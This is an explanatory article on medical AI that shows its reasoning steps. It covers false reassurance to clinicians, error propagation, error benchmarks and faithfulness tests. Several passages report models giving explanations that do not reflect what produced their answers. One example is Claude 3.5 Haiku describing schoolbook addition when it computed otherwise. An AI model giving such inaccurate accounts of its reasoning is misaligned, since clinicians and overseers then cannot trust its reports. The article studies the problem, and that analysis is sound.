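# Medical AI that shows its reasoning steps and the risk of false reassurance to clinicians

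## What a clinician sees when medical AI shows its reasoning

Many medical AI tools now give reasons with their answers. A doctor who asks for a diagnosis may get several paragraphs that work from the patient's symptoms and scans to a disease. These reasons are meant to help the doctor judge the answer. But they can also make a wrong answer look well supported, and a doctor who cannot judge the steps may take their fluency as a sign that the answer is right.

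In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in which radiologists diagnosed patients from short written cases and scans. One case describes a 59-year-old woman with four days of pain in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket, more masses in the liver, swollen lymph nodes and diseased vertebrae. Surgeons removed the eye to relieve her pain and obtain tissue for diagnosis. Some of the radiologists also read a text by GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. The text opens with a diagnosis, metastatic ocular melanoma (a cancer of the eye that has spread), and gives six reasons, each under its own heading.

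The diagnosis is correct, but one of the reasons given for it is not. The text cites the removal of the eye under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", but the vignette contains no laboratory result, and the surgeons took the tissue to get a diagnosis. A radiologist would probably notice the error, but a hurried doctor from another field might well count the removal as the strongest item on the list.

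No harm follows here, because the answer is right. But the same prompt led GPT-4 to a wrong diagnosis in four of the trial's 20 cases, and those diagnoses came with explanations too. False reassurance occurs when an explanation makes a doctor more confident in a wrong answer. If the doctor would have accepted the wrong diagnosis without the explanation, the explanation did not cause the mistake. A test for false reassurance therefore has to compare doctors who saw a wrong answer with its explanation to doctors who saw the same answer without it.

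### Where the text comes from

GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text one piece at a time, each based on the text before it. Developers first train an LLM to predict the next piece across a very large amount of text. A chain of thought is step-by-step text that the model writes on the way to an answer. At first, users got one by asking for it in the prompt. Developers later began training models to produce it. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical LLMs, calls systems that have learned to reason at length before they answer "large reasoning models" and gives OpenAI's o1 series as its example. The full text that a reasoning model writes before its answer is its reasoning trace.

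How a medical model is trained can affect how much its reasoning steps are worth. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how many medical models learn their reasoning from examples written by a stronger "teacher" model, so a model may sound like a careful diagnostician partly because it learned that style from its teacher. The paper also describes reinforcement learning, which rewards some of a model's outputs and strengthens the habits that produced them. Some developers reward sound reasoning, but others reward only a correct final answer, in which case nothing in the training directly penalises a bad step on the way to a good answer.

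The reasoning a clinician reads can arise in four ways. In the simplest, the model writes its steps and then its answer. Each piece of text depends on the text before it, so the steps can shape the answer. But they may not, because something in the question may already have determined the answer. Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for the degree to which displayed reasoning reflects what determined the answer, and they have built tests for it.

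A model can also write its explanation after its answer is fixed. The text about the blind eye is an example of such a post-hoc explanation. Spitzer and colleagues call this format "chain-of-thought", and their prompt asked GPT-4 to diagnose the patient and explain step by step. In the printed example, however, GPT-4 gave the diagnosis in the first sentence, so the six reasons that followed cannot have contributed to it. In at least this case, the trial tested reasons given after the answer, which matters when it is used as evidence about chains of thought.

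Sometimes one model explains another model's output. Suppose an image classifier gives an X-ray a 90% probability of pneumonia, and an LLM receives the image and the number and writes a paragraph justifying the result. The LLM has no access to the classifier's calculation, so it may describe a shadow in the lower lung when the classifier responded to a marker in the corner of the film.

Lastly, a product may hide the reasoning trace and show a summary instead. A trace can be long and full of false starts, so a summary saves a busy reader time. But it may leave out a doubt or a rejected diagnosis that the clinician might have wanted to see. Faithfulness can then fail both between the calculation and the trace and between the trace and the summary. A clinician usually cannot tell from the wording alone which of these routes produced the text on the screen.

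### The forms it takes

Step-by-step text is one of several formats, and the trial shows how much can change with the format. Spitzer and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same cases with three different prompts. The plainest prompt asked only for a diagnosis. The resulting "standard output" averaged about 63 words and sometimes included a short reason or a paraphrase of the case. For the woman with the blind eye, GPT-4 diagnosed metastatic cancer, probably from the eye and possibly a melanoma.

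Another prompt asked for a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. The response was about 209 words long and gave five conditions in order of likelihood, with a short comment on each. For the same woman, it listed metastatic carcinoma, orbital lymphoma, orbital pseudotumor, orbital sarcoma and sarcoidosis. It omitted melanoma, the correct diagnosis, so a doctor could weigh all five entries carefully without ever considering it. Doctors value differentials as a guard against settling too early on one idea, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five may look complete and discourage the reader from thinking of a sixth.

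The step-by-step text averaged about 189 words. It gives the reader more to check than a bare answer, because each step includes a finding the reader can look up in the chart or on the scan. But it gives only the case for a single diagnosis. The text about the eye includes no finding that counts against melanoma.

Two other formats use little or no text. A heat map colours the parts of a scan that most influenced the model's output. It can show that the model responded to the wrong area, but it does not explain why the right area would indicate cancer rather than a scar. Other systems retrieve past cases that have known diagnoses and similar scans or records. The clinician can then compare the cases directly, although the software may have matched them on features that are not medically important.

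### Why designers wanted explanations

People have wanted medical programs to explain themselves for about half a century. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and the drugs to treat them, using if-then rules that its builders had collected from experts. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's leaders recall that its explanations began as a debugging aid, when Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in programming code. Colleagues saw that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. In 1973 Anthony Gorry, who worked on a kidney-disease program at M.I.T., published an essay arguing that such a program must identify its steps and facts so that an expert can correct them. The MYCIN group adopted this goal and added a second, which was to encourage physicians to accept the program.

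*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a printed session that shows the finished system's two main commands, WHY and HOW. MYCIN prints a question about whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program prints the rule behind the question. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen), and if the infection did not start in hospital, there is strong evidence, 0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty, that the organism belongs to the enterobacteria. A second WHY brings up the larger goal that this rule serves. The doctor can also type HOW to see where any listed fact came from. In the session, MYCIN traces one fact to another rule and the gram stain result to the doctor, who had entered it.

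MYCIN's explanations were faithful because they came from a record of the rules the program had run. An LLM's explanation is not guaranteed to be faithful, since the LLM writes it by the same process as all its other text. But a faithful explanation can still fail to help its reader. MYCIN's builders found that the program could print a rule but could not explain the mechanism that made it true, so a reader who did not already know the medicine had little basis for judging the rule.

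In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 demands on a computer consultant from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions rated highest, at 1.42, while "Should never make an incorrect diagnosis" rated second lowest, at −0.45. This doesn't show that the physicians cared more for explanation than for accuracy, because the second item asked for perfection, which no human consultant offers. The sample also leaned towards physicians curious about computers, since 85 of the 146 had signed up for a course on medical computing. Still, the ranking fits the sensible view that if a consultant will sometimes be wrong, its user needs a way to find out when.

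The main argument for showing a model's reasoning is still that clinicians can check it. Boj Friedrich Hoppe, a senior author of the radiology trial, said in a news item from LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich university hospital, that a plausible-sounding answer is not enough and that physicians must be able to follow which findings support a diagnosis and where it is uncertain. Displayed steps can also draw attention to something the reader had not considered. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), expert radiologists wrote reports with a model's full reasoning in front of them. One of them rethought a conclusion after the text connected an enlarged heart with diffuse haziness on the film and proposed heart failure. Average reading time for abnormal films fell from about 5.5 minutes to about 2.5, but the radiologists could also paste from a ready-made report,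 so the reasoning does not explain the whole reduction.

Another motive for showing reasoning is teaching. MYCIN's designers expected that users who learned something from a program would come back to it, and a trainee may learn more from a worked argument than from a diagnosis alone. A third motive is accountability. The doctor is morally and legally responsible for the decision, as the MYCIN group stressed, and so needs to understand the grounds for it. Regulators have since given makers legal reasons to show the basis of a recommendation.

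Showing an AI's reasoning to win clinicians' trust causes trouble when the advice is bad. *Critique of impure reason* argues that visible reasoning builds trust and so speeds the adoption of medical AI. The MYCIN group gave five reasons for explanation: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. These aims are compatible when the advice is good. When it is bad, an explanation that helps readers verify the advice should lower their trust, while one that merely persuades will raise it.

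### What tools in use in 2026 display

Several products now offer doctors this kind of clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice. Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Expert AI* answers questions from the company's medical reference work, UpToDate. It divides each response into assumptions, a direct answer and clinical context, with links to the source articles and a side panel for the rationale. The assumptions may be the most useful part, since a doctor can see without special expertise that the software has wrongly assumed the patient is not pregnant. Wolters Kluwer also advertises "full clinical reasoning steps" and calls validation simple. In a 2025 press release, it offers the "step-by-step rationale used to generate" each answer. The company is therefore claiming that the rationale is faithful, meaning that it shows how the software actually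 produced the answer, but a clinician cannot test this from the screen.

OpenAI offers verified clinicians in the United States a version of its chatbot called *ChatGPT for Clinicians*. Its answers cite sources by title, journal, author and publication date, according to the company's help page. On the same page, OpenAI lists reasoning through differentials as a common use and tells clinicians to verify information independently as appropriate. OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for physicians, added a feature called "Why Was This Source Cited?" in 2023. Its DeepConsult agent uses reasoning models to cross-reference hundreds of studies, and OpenEvidence says the agent works while the physician sees the next patient.

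Citations and reasoning steps support different checks. A citation lets a doctor confirm that a journal printed a statement, but not that the statement applies to a particular patient, given their age, history and scans. Diagnoses often go wrong at that inference.

### Following the advice, and judging the reasons

Adherence means following the AI's advice and overriding means rejecting it. Spitzer and colleagues measured adherence as the share of cases in which a radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's, and counted the rest as overriding. This measure is practical but crude, because a radiologist who would have reached the same diagnosis alone also counts as adherent. Clinicians should ideally follow correct advice and override wrong advice, so an adherence rate averaged over both kinds of advice can hide a failure to do either.

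Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. It can occur when the AI gives an answer alone, whereas false reassurance requires an explanation that has made the reader more confident. Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. A well-calibrated doctor who feels 90% sure of each of a hundred diagnoses will be right about ninety times. Polished text does little to help a reader's calibration. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that fluent output can omit critical alternatives, amplify a false premise in the question or convey unjustified certainty.

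Much confusion about displayed reasoning comes from treating three questions as one: whether the reasoning is medically correct, whether it is faithful to what produced the answer, and whether it persuades the reader. Almost any combination of answers is possible. If MYCIN had used a bad rule, its explanation would have reported that rule faithfully. An LLM can give textbook-quality reasons for a diagnosis it reached in some other way. GPT-4 supported a correct diagnosis with an error, under the heading "Pathological Confirmation," which sounds like a laboratory report.

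How persuasive an explanation is depends on its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a reader, whether or not it is faithful or correct. Current systems are very good at writing plausible explanations. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) reports a blinded comparison of diagnostic discussions written by CaBot, an AI system, with expert physicians' discussions of the same cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Five internists identified the author correctly in 16 of 62 attempts, fewer than expected by chance. One of them praised a CaBot text for its "human speech patterns" and thought the physician's text sounded like AI. The internists also scored CaBot's texts higher, including on how well each diagnosis was justified.

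## How one wrong step leads to a wrong diagnosis

Because an LLM builds on its own earlier sentences, a mistake in one step can become a premise for the next. Suppose a tired patient's notes give a haemoglobin level of 13.8, which is normal, but the model reports it as 8.3 in its first step. In the next three steps, it attributes the tiredness to anaemia, concludes that the ibuprofen on the patient's drug list has caused bleeding, and recommends an urgent endoscopy to look for an ulcer. Only the first step misstates the notes. The later steps would be reasonable for a patient with a haemoglobin of 8.3, so a doctor who doesn't check the laboratory report will find little to object to.

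Invented findings can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. If a model writes that a biopsy showed cancer when nobody took a biopsy, its next step may discuss the stage of the cancer. The patient's notes remain in the model's input, so the model can still detect the conflict and correct itself. But it may not, and the false statement is now part of the input too.

This account assumes that the written steps influence the answer. They don't always, but experiments that alter the steps show that they can. In *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (2025), a study of who should be responsible for a misdiagnosis, researchers took 1,500 cases that all the models they tested could diagnose correctly. They then altered randomly chosen reasoning steps to make the models reach wrong diagnoses. Because they caused the errors deliberately, the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

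Correcting a wrong step can lead the model to the right answer. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used software to flag steps that probably contained a factual error. The model then received relevant medical statements and rewrote the flagged step, keeping the earlier ones. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, from 57% to about 82% on medical entrance exam questions and from 50% to about 59% on harder cases from a medical journal. Part of this gain surely comes from the added statements, which a much stronger model had written for the purpose, so the gain does not measure only the harm done by the bad steps.

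### How small error rates add up

If each step in a chain of reasoning is right with probability p, and errors occur independently, all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. Ten steps that are each 98% reliable are all correct about 82% of the time. If each step is 95% reliable, that falls to about 60%. For all ten steps to be correct 95% of the time, each would need to be about 99.5% reliable.

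These figures give the chance that a chain contains no errors, which differs from the chance that the diagnosis is right, partly because models sometimes correct their own mistakes. If a model caught and repaired a third of its wrong steps, its effective reliability would rise from 95% to 96.7% per step, and the share of ten-step chains with no uncorrected errors would rise from 60% to 71%.

Models vary widely in how often they recover from a poor first diagnosis. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested 32 models on OncoRounds, a set of 20 invented cases of blood cancer. Each case has three rounds, and in each round the model requests information one item at a time and then commits to a diagnosis. In 323 runs, the first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, and 34% of those runs ended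 with a fully correct one. Claude Opus 4.5 recovered in all six of its runs that began this way, while Qwen3 Next 80B recovered in one of 14. This measure is harsh, because the last round requires a more precise diagnosis than the first, and it tracks whole diagnoses rather than single steps. Even so, the models differ too much for any single correction rate to be useful.

Errors also tend to cluster, as they do in the haemoglobin example if every step that relies on the misreading is counted. If each step is 95% reliable, a ten-step chain contains 0.5 wrong steps on average. If the errors are independent, about 40% of chains contain at least one. If wrong steps always came in groups of five, the same average would mean that only 10% of chains contained any errors, but each of those would contain five. The average error rate per step is therefore a poor guide to how many patients would receive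 a flawed argument.

Many steps hardly matter. In *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared chains that began with the same steps, but where one chain continued for one more step. They estimated the extra step's contribution from the change in a quality score. About 15% of steps substantially raised the score of a chain whose conclusion matched the reference answer. Another 59% left a good chain's score roughly unchanged, and 19% made the chain worse. If a diagnosis depends on only three of ten steps, and each is 95% reliable, all three will be right about 86% of the time.

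Self-correction, clustered errors and steps that don't affect the diagnosis all make the simple calculation too pessimistic. It can also be too optimistic, because a hard case may make every step less reliable, and ten true statements can still miss the diagnosis if the model's reasoning omits the decisive test.

### Where an error enters and where it shows

In the haemoglobin example, a doctor might not become suspicious until the endoscopy, three steps after the misreading. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies the gap between the step that introduces an error and the step where it becomes visible. The paper applies two checks to each step. The incoming check tests whether the question and the earlier steps support the step, and the outgoing check tests whether the step is a valid basis for the next one.

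Ordinary step-by-step checking uses only the incoming check and blames the first step that fails it. Wang and colleagues also flag any step that passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one, meaning it seems justified by what came before but does not support what comes next. This only adds flags, so the first flagged step may be earlier than under ordinary checking but never later.

They also prove that incoming checks alone cannot be enough. Two chains can pass the incoming check at every step even though, in one of them, the first step fails to support the second. A forward-only checker gets identical results for both chains, so it must give them the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them.

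A failed outgoing check does not show which of two neighbouring steps is wrong, so the method breaks the doubtful passage into smaller pieces and checks again. If the problem persists, a model lists at most five suspect steps and rewrites each one. If rewriting a step removes the inconsistency, that step is more likely to be the source.

The haemoglobin example shows a limit of this approach. A haemoglobin of 8.3 supports a diagnosis of anaemia, so the misreading passes the outgoing check, and the later steps pass both checks because they agree with the false number. Only comparing the first step with the laboratory report catches the error. A reader therefore learns little from checking the steps of an internally consistent chain against one another.

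Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about what is injuring the insulin-producing cells in the pancreas of a ten-year-old boy with new type 1 diabetes. Step 2 of the altered chain asserts a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4 plausibly discuss inherited risk and the immune cells involved. Step 5 then refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells make insulin and furosemide is a diuretic. A forward-only method identified step 5 as the error, whereas the new method traced it to step 2. The example is a little artificial, since a hasty claim about causes would not normally lead anyone to confuse insulin with a diuretic. But it shows well how an absurd mistake late in a chain can draw attention away from a less obvious one near the start.

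The researchers inserted errors into half of the 450 medical chains in the wider test. Across four checking models, the new method found the first wrong step in 27% to 42% of the flawed chains, compared with 12% to 34% for the forward-only method. It also raised more false alarms. With Qwen2.5-32B, it passed 71% of the sound chains, compared with 82% for the forward-only method. The same model located the first error in 68% of flawed solutions to school mathematics problems but in only 40% of flawed medical chains. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of medicine to statements that seem plausible on their own even after the reasoning has gone wrong.

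The distance between the step that causes an error and the step where it appears matters more as reasoning chains get longer. In a task involving repeated addition, both methods scored above 98% on the smallest problems, but on the largest the forward-only method scored 47% and the new one 57%. A doctor who corrects the first step that looks wrong may therefore leave the actual cause in place.

### What kinds of step go wrong

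*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest catalogue of medical reasoning errors among these studies. It tests step checkers (process reward models), which are models that score each reasoning step as right or wrong. The questions came from seven medical collections. Some included expert explanations, and a model generated the reasoning for the rest. The researchers kept generated reasoning only if it reached the correct answer.

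They then mapped how the evidence in each chain leads to the conclusion, and marked which steps others depend on and which protect the patient. LLMs used this map to insert specific errors at chosen points. Software compared the old and new text to confirm which steps had changed, and 86 physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the results. The test set has 6,500 questions, each with one correct and one flawed chain, and 113,910 labelled steps in total.

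The benchmark files its 14 error types under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. The table regroups them by what has gone wrong.

| What has gone wrong | Error types in MedPRMBench |
|---|---|
| False information | A wrong medical fact; an invented finding or result; an altered number |
| Poor fit to the patient | Disregard of the patient's circumstances; a missing safety check |
| Broken logic | A contradiction; a circular argument; a reversed order of causes or events; a missing step that later steps need |
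| Neglected alternatives | Unjustified confidence; dismissal of other valid solutions; a differential diagnosis that is too narrow |
| Clutter | A redundant step; a misleading distraction |

A reader without much medical knowledge can catch some of these errors, such as an altered number, by checking the chart. A missing safety check is harder to notice because the text doesn't show what was left out. The reader has to know already that a careful doctor would have asked about, say, an allergy.

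One example from the benchmark concerns an immature teratoma, a tumour that arises from reproductive cells. Step 5 of the flawed chain includes a result for alpha-fetoprotein (AFP), a blood marker that helps doctors identify and monitor such tumours, but the case contains no AFP result. Steps 8 and 9 rely on the invented result, yet the final diagnosis is correct, presumably because the rest of the case already pointed to a teratoma.

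This chain would pass a check of the final answer alone, as would GPT-4's "Pathological Confirmation" of the eye melanoma. But the invented AFP result could still cause harm. Doctors use AFP to follow patients after treatment, so a doctor who copied the number into the record might later compare a real result with an invented baseline.

The flawed chains average 9.6 steps, of which 3.3 are wrong, and the first error comes at step 3.2 on average. These figures don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose which errors to insert and where. Under their grading rules, 97% of the flawed test chains fall into the two most serious categories. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because even trained readers with time to spare disagree about whether a medical step is wrong. When different physicians independently labelled the same 5,763 steps, they agreed on 85% of them, for a kappa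 of 0.69 after correcting for chance agreement.

### Which faults do the most damage

Zhu and colleagues also inserted errors on purpose, but they wanted to know how much each kind of fault lowers the quality of a chain. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote the chains for three sets of medical questions, and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored them. The researchers used seven kinds of damage:

- adding irrelevant steps from another question
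- shuffling the order of the steps
- multiplying numbers by a random factor between 2 and 10
- deleting key steps
- replacing steps with reasoning from another question
- putting wrong steps before a correct chain
- putting wrong steps after a correct chain

Irrelevant or replaced steps lowered the overall score by 27% to 51%, while wrong numbers and missing key steps lowered it by only 4% to 7%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score was 0.477 when the wrong steps came at the end and 0.540 when they came at the start. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reorganisation damages reasoning chains more than individual factual errors do.

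That conclusion holds for the score but probably not for patients. A tenfold error in a potassium level or a drug dose can kill someone, and a safety measure that barely changes in response doesn't fully capture that danger. The score changes so little partly because, among the qualities that raise it, coherence has a weight of 0.30 and agreement with the correct answer only 0.10. A chain with one wrong number still reads well, so a judge that rewards coherence will penalize the error too little, and a hurried doctor may overlook it.

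The experiment also provides limited evidence about error propagation, because Zhu and colleagues damaged finished chains and scored them again without letting the model continue from the damaged step. The results show how poorly a judge rates a faulty chain, not how far a model follows its own mistake. Three specialists in geriatric medicine each rated 300 chains and broadly agreed with the automatic scores, which supports the scores as a measure of general quality.

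The most worrying result is that chains can score highly for coherence and still contain invented medical claims. When Zhu and colleagues sorted about 87,000 chains into groups, 12.4% fell into one they call "coherent but wrong". These chains averaged 0.942 for overall quality, close to the 0.999 of the best group, but most of their conclusions did not match the correct answers. The judge rated their level of invented or unsupported claims at 0.425, against 0.029 in the best group. The 12.4% figure depends on the mix of errors the researchers inserted, so it does not predict how often such chains would occur in a hospital.

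### Cases in which a model's own error led it astray

Models also make such errors on their own. Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, gave GPT-4 real notes from cancer clinics and asked it to reason step by step. They used 600 answers about 40 patients with breast or pancreatic cancer to develop a scheme for classifying errors. They then applied it to 822 answers about 24 patients with prostate cancer, after removing the doctors' assessments and plans from the notes. Two reviewers looked for the earliest error in each chain of reasoning, so that they would not also count mistakes that followed from it.

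GPT-4 made errors in 23% of its answers, and about 85% of those errors were failures of reasoning rather than comprehension. Kenaston and colleagues name several types of error after human biases. Anchoring bias means giving too much weight to one piece of information. Confirmation bias means favouring information that fits an early impression without checking whether it is relevant. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* illustrates anchoring with a made-up case. A patient with known epilepsy collapses, and a heart tracing shows complete heart block, which can also cause a collapse. The model gives too much weight to the epilepsy and diagnoses a seizure.

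These names describe patterns in the text and don't imply that a model has a human mind. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) traces the patterns to statistical associations in the training data and to models' limited grasp of causes. Models don't anchor because of fatigue or pride, so remedies that address those causes in people won't work on models.

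Kenaston and colleagues then had clinicians rate 487 answers that recommended a course of action, from 1 (potentially harmful) to 5 (clinically optimal). Answers with reasoning errors scored markedly lower and departed more often from American cancer guidelines. Anchoring, confirmation bias and leaving out important information were especially common in potentially harmful recommendations. This is good evidence that faulty reasoning and bad advice occur together, but it does not prove that one caused the other in each case, because a medically complex patient could lead to both. The study also covers only one old model and did not ask doctors to answer the same questions.

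*When AI joins the table* compared an LLM's advice with the decisions of a hospital's sarcoma board, a group of specialists who plan treatment for soft-tissue cancers. Two sarcoma experts reviewed all the outputs for invented or unsupported content. In one case, the model wrongly assumed that the patient had already had surgery and recommended adjuvant radiotherapy, which follows an operation. The patient was in fact on a neoadjuvant course, meaning treatment before an operation. The recommendation made sense for a patient whose tumour had already been removed, so a reader who checked only whether it followed from the model's account would have accepted it. Any member of the board could have caught the error by checking the patient's history.

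The experts found only four such errors. Another of these involved tumour markers, substances in the blood that can indicate cancer. The model misinterpreted the tests, which doctors had ordered because the patient had once had rectal cancer. Interpreting a test requires knowing why a doctor ordered it as well as what it showed, and the model's reasoning can be wrong about either.

The OncoRounds results suggest that not every wrong diagnosis comes from a wrong step. Braitsch and colleagues had an AI judge look for errors in 1,008 reasoning traces from their invented cases, and one of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50. The judge found an error in only 9% of the traces, although fewer than half of the diagnoses in the last round were fully correct. This is partly because the judge assessed each step by the information the diagnosing model had at the time, and did not count an incomplete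 investigation as a reasoning error. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds, but 26% in the last, which contained the genetic results needed for a precise diagnosis.

A model's reasoning can therefore be good but cover too little. The same judge gave 91% of the traces at least 6 out of 10, a threshold that earlier work had proposed for high-quality clinical reasoning. Yet the models' average overall accuracy was 56%. Models with higher reasoning scores tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.56, but the quality of a single trace is a poor guide to whether its diagnosis is right.

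### When writing out the steps lowers accuracy

If each step is another chance to go wrong, a model might sometimes do better to answer directly. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, using 95 models and 87 tasks in nine languages. The tasks drew on health records, case reports and online consultations, and included finding diagnoses, extracting facts and answering questions. Each model did every task twice, once when asked for only the answer and once when asked to reason step by step first.

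Of the 95 models, 82 (86%) had lower average scores when asked for their reasoning steps. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 points out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. Weaker models generally lost more. Thirteen models improved, but none by more than 2.2 points. The direction of the effect stayed the same when the researchers reworded the prompts for four of the models.

Step-by-step prompting has often helped on mathematics problems, but many of the clinical tasks ask a model to find something in a messy document, which takes less reasoning and leaves more room for misreading. The scoring may also contribute to the result, since some tasks reward an exact format or close overlap with a reference text, and a long preamble could lower the score on either. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 normally write a trace whatever the prompt requests, so for them the study compares different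 amounts of reasoning. The study is strong evidence against the assumption that visible steps make an answer more accurate, but it is weaker evidence about difficult diagnoses, and all of the models it tested are now old.

Wu and colleagues looked for accumulating errors by sorting four models' answers by reasoning length and comparing scores with and without reasoning steps on the same questions. Reasoning lowered scores more as the chains grew longer. For GPT-4o, the drop was about 5% for the shortest chains and about 15% for the longest. Harder questions do get longer reasoning, but scores for direct answers to those questions fell much less, so difficulty explains only part of the pattern. Zhu and colleagues saw something similar in their chains, where quality held steady for four steps and dipped at the fifth. Beyond the sixth, their measure of agreement with the correct answer had fallen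 from 0.87 to 0.66. Accumulating errors would produce this result, but so would a model writing more steps because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

Numbers, units and abbreviations for laboratory tests appeared more often in reasoning chains that ended in a wrong answer. Reasoning reduced accuracy less when a chain mentioned more of the medical concepts in the patient's record and introduced fewer that were not there. Both findings fit the view that errors often start when a model reads the record, before it draws any difficult inference.

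Wu and colleagues also used OpenAI's o3 to look for faults in the reasoning of four other models on three hospital tasks. It found unsupported claims in 8% of GPT-4o's reasoning chains and in 23% to 28% of the other three models' chains. A clinical expert who reviewed a sample of 200 confirmed nearly all the faults o3 had reported, but this doesn't show how many it missed. The expert also noted that some chains treated a condition from the patient's past as a current one. A doctor who searches the record for that condition will find it, and has to check the date as well to notice the error.

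## Whether the displayed steps are what produced the answer

A doctor who checks every step against the record still assumes that those steps led the model to its answer. Suppose a 58-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with burning chest pain. The triage note reads "probably reflux". The doctor gives the whole record to an LLM, which also diagnoses reflux and points out that the pain began after a large meal and that an antacid helped. Both statements are true. But the model may have taken its diagnosis from the triage note, and might have diagnosed a heart attack if the note had read "probably cardiac".

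The table gives four explanations the model might write for this patient. Troponin is a blood marker of heart damage.

| Displayed reasoning | Correct? | Faithful? | What the doctor learns by checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the meal and the antacid, which did determine the answer | Yes | Yes | Whether the model had good enough grounds |
| Cites the meal and the antacid, but the triage note determined the answer | Yes | No | That the findings are real, but not that the model copied the diagnosis |
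| Cites a normal heart tracing, because the model misread an abnormal one and relied on it | No | Yes | That the diagnosis rests on an error |
| Cites a normal troponin that nobody measured, but the triage note determined the answer | No | No | That the text is unreliable, though correcting it might not change the answer |

All four are plausible. If the model had written that it was following the triage note, its explanation would have been much less impressive, but it would have been faithful and more useful, because the doctor would have seen that the model had added nothing to the nurse's opinion.

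The second explanation is the hardest to catch because proofreading for false statements cannot reveal a cause that the text omits. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same point about the checklists that researchers use to grade medical reasoning, which verify a model's statements but not what caused them. To measure faithfulness, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes too.

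*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides faithfulness into conditions that such experiments can test: each step should matter to the answer, the answer should depend on the steps, and the steps should include every critical factor, though not every internal calculation. Researchers often skip these tests. In a sample of chain-of-thought research from 2024 and 2025, 14 of the 35 medical papers relied on the written steps as a true account of the model's computation.

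The displayed steps can differ from the computation behind the answer because an LLM computes many things at once but writes a single line of argument. Barez and colleagues describe how Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. The model partly used something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size, but when asked how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying. This kind of tracing is slow and needs access to the model's internals, so most medical studies test the model's behaviour instead.

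### Removing the evidence that a step cites

In a deletion test, researchers record a model's answer and its reasons, then remove one reason and ask again. If the answer changes, they count that reason as a cause of the original answer.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. These are closed models, so outsiders can study only their inputs and outputs. Each model gave an answer and up to five steps, and supported each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time, and only 10% to 12% of these deletions changed the answer.

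One of the printed questions shows why this may be less damning than it sounds. It describes a baby with repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and white blood cells with large microbe-filled bubbles. Together these point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. The first step quotes "recurrent bacterial infections". The researchers blanked out those words, but the question still mentioned the silver hair and, in the next sentence, the baby's hospital stays for bacterial infections. If the answer stayed the same, the model could still have used the infections.

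A step that can be removed without changing the answer may therefore be redundant rather than false. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that can find the square root of 144 by more than one route, so it still answers 12 when researchers delete "144 = 12 × 12" from its working.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. For ChatGPT-5, 31% of deletions on questions it had got wrong led to the right answer, while 5% of deletions on questions it had got right led to a wrong one. But the model had got only eight questions wrong, and its overall accuracy fell slightly, from 92% to 90%, so this is weak evidence that its stated reasons were hindering it.

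*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a larger deletion test of six models on 150 exam questions. The models included GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma (which Google trained on medical text) and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. Removing a concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time, with rates ranging from 13% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 33% for DeepSeek-R1.

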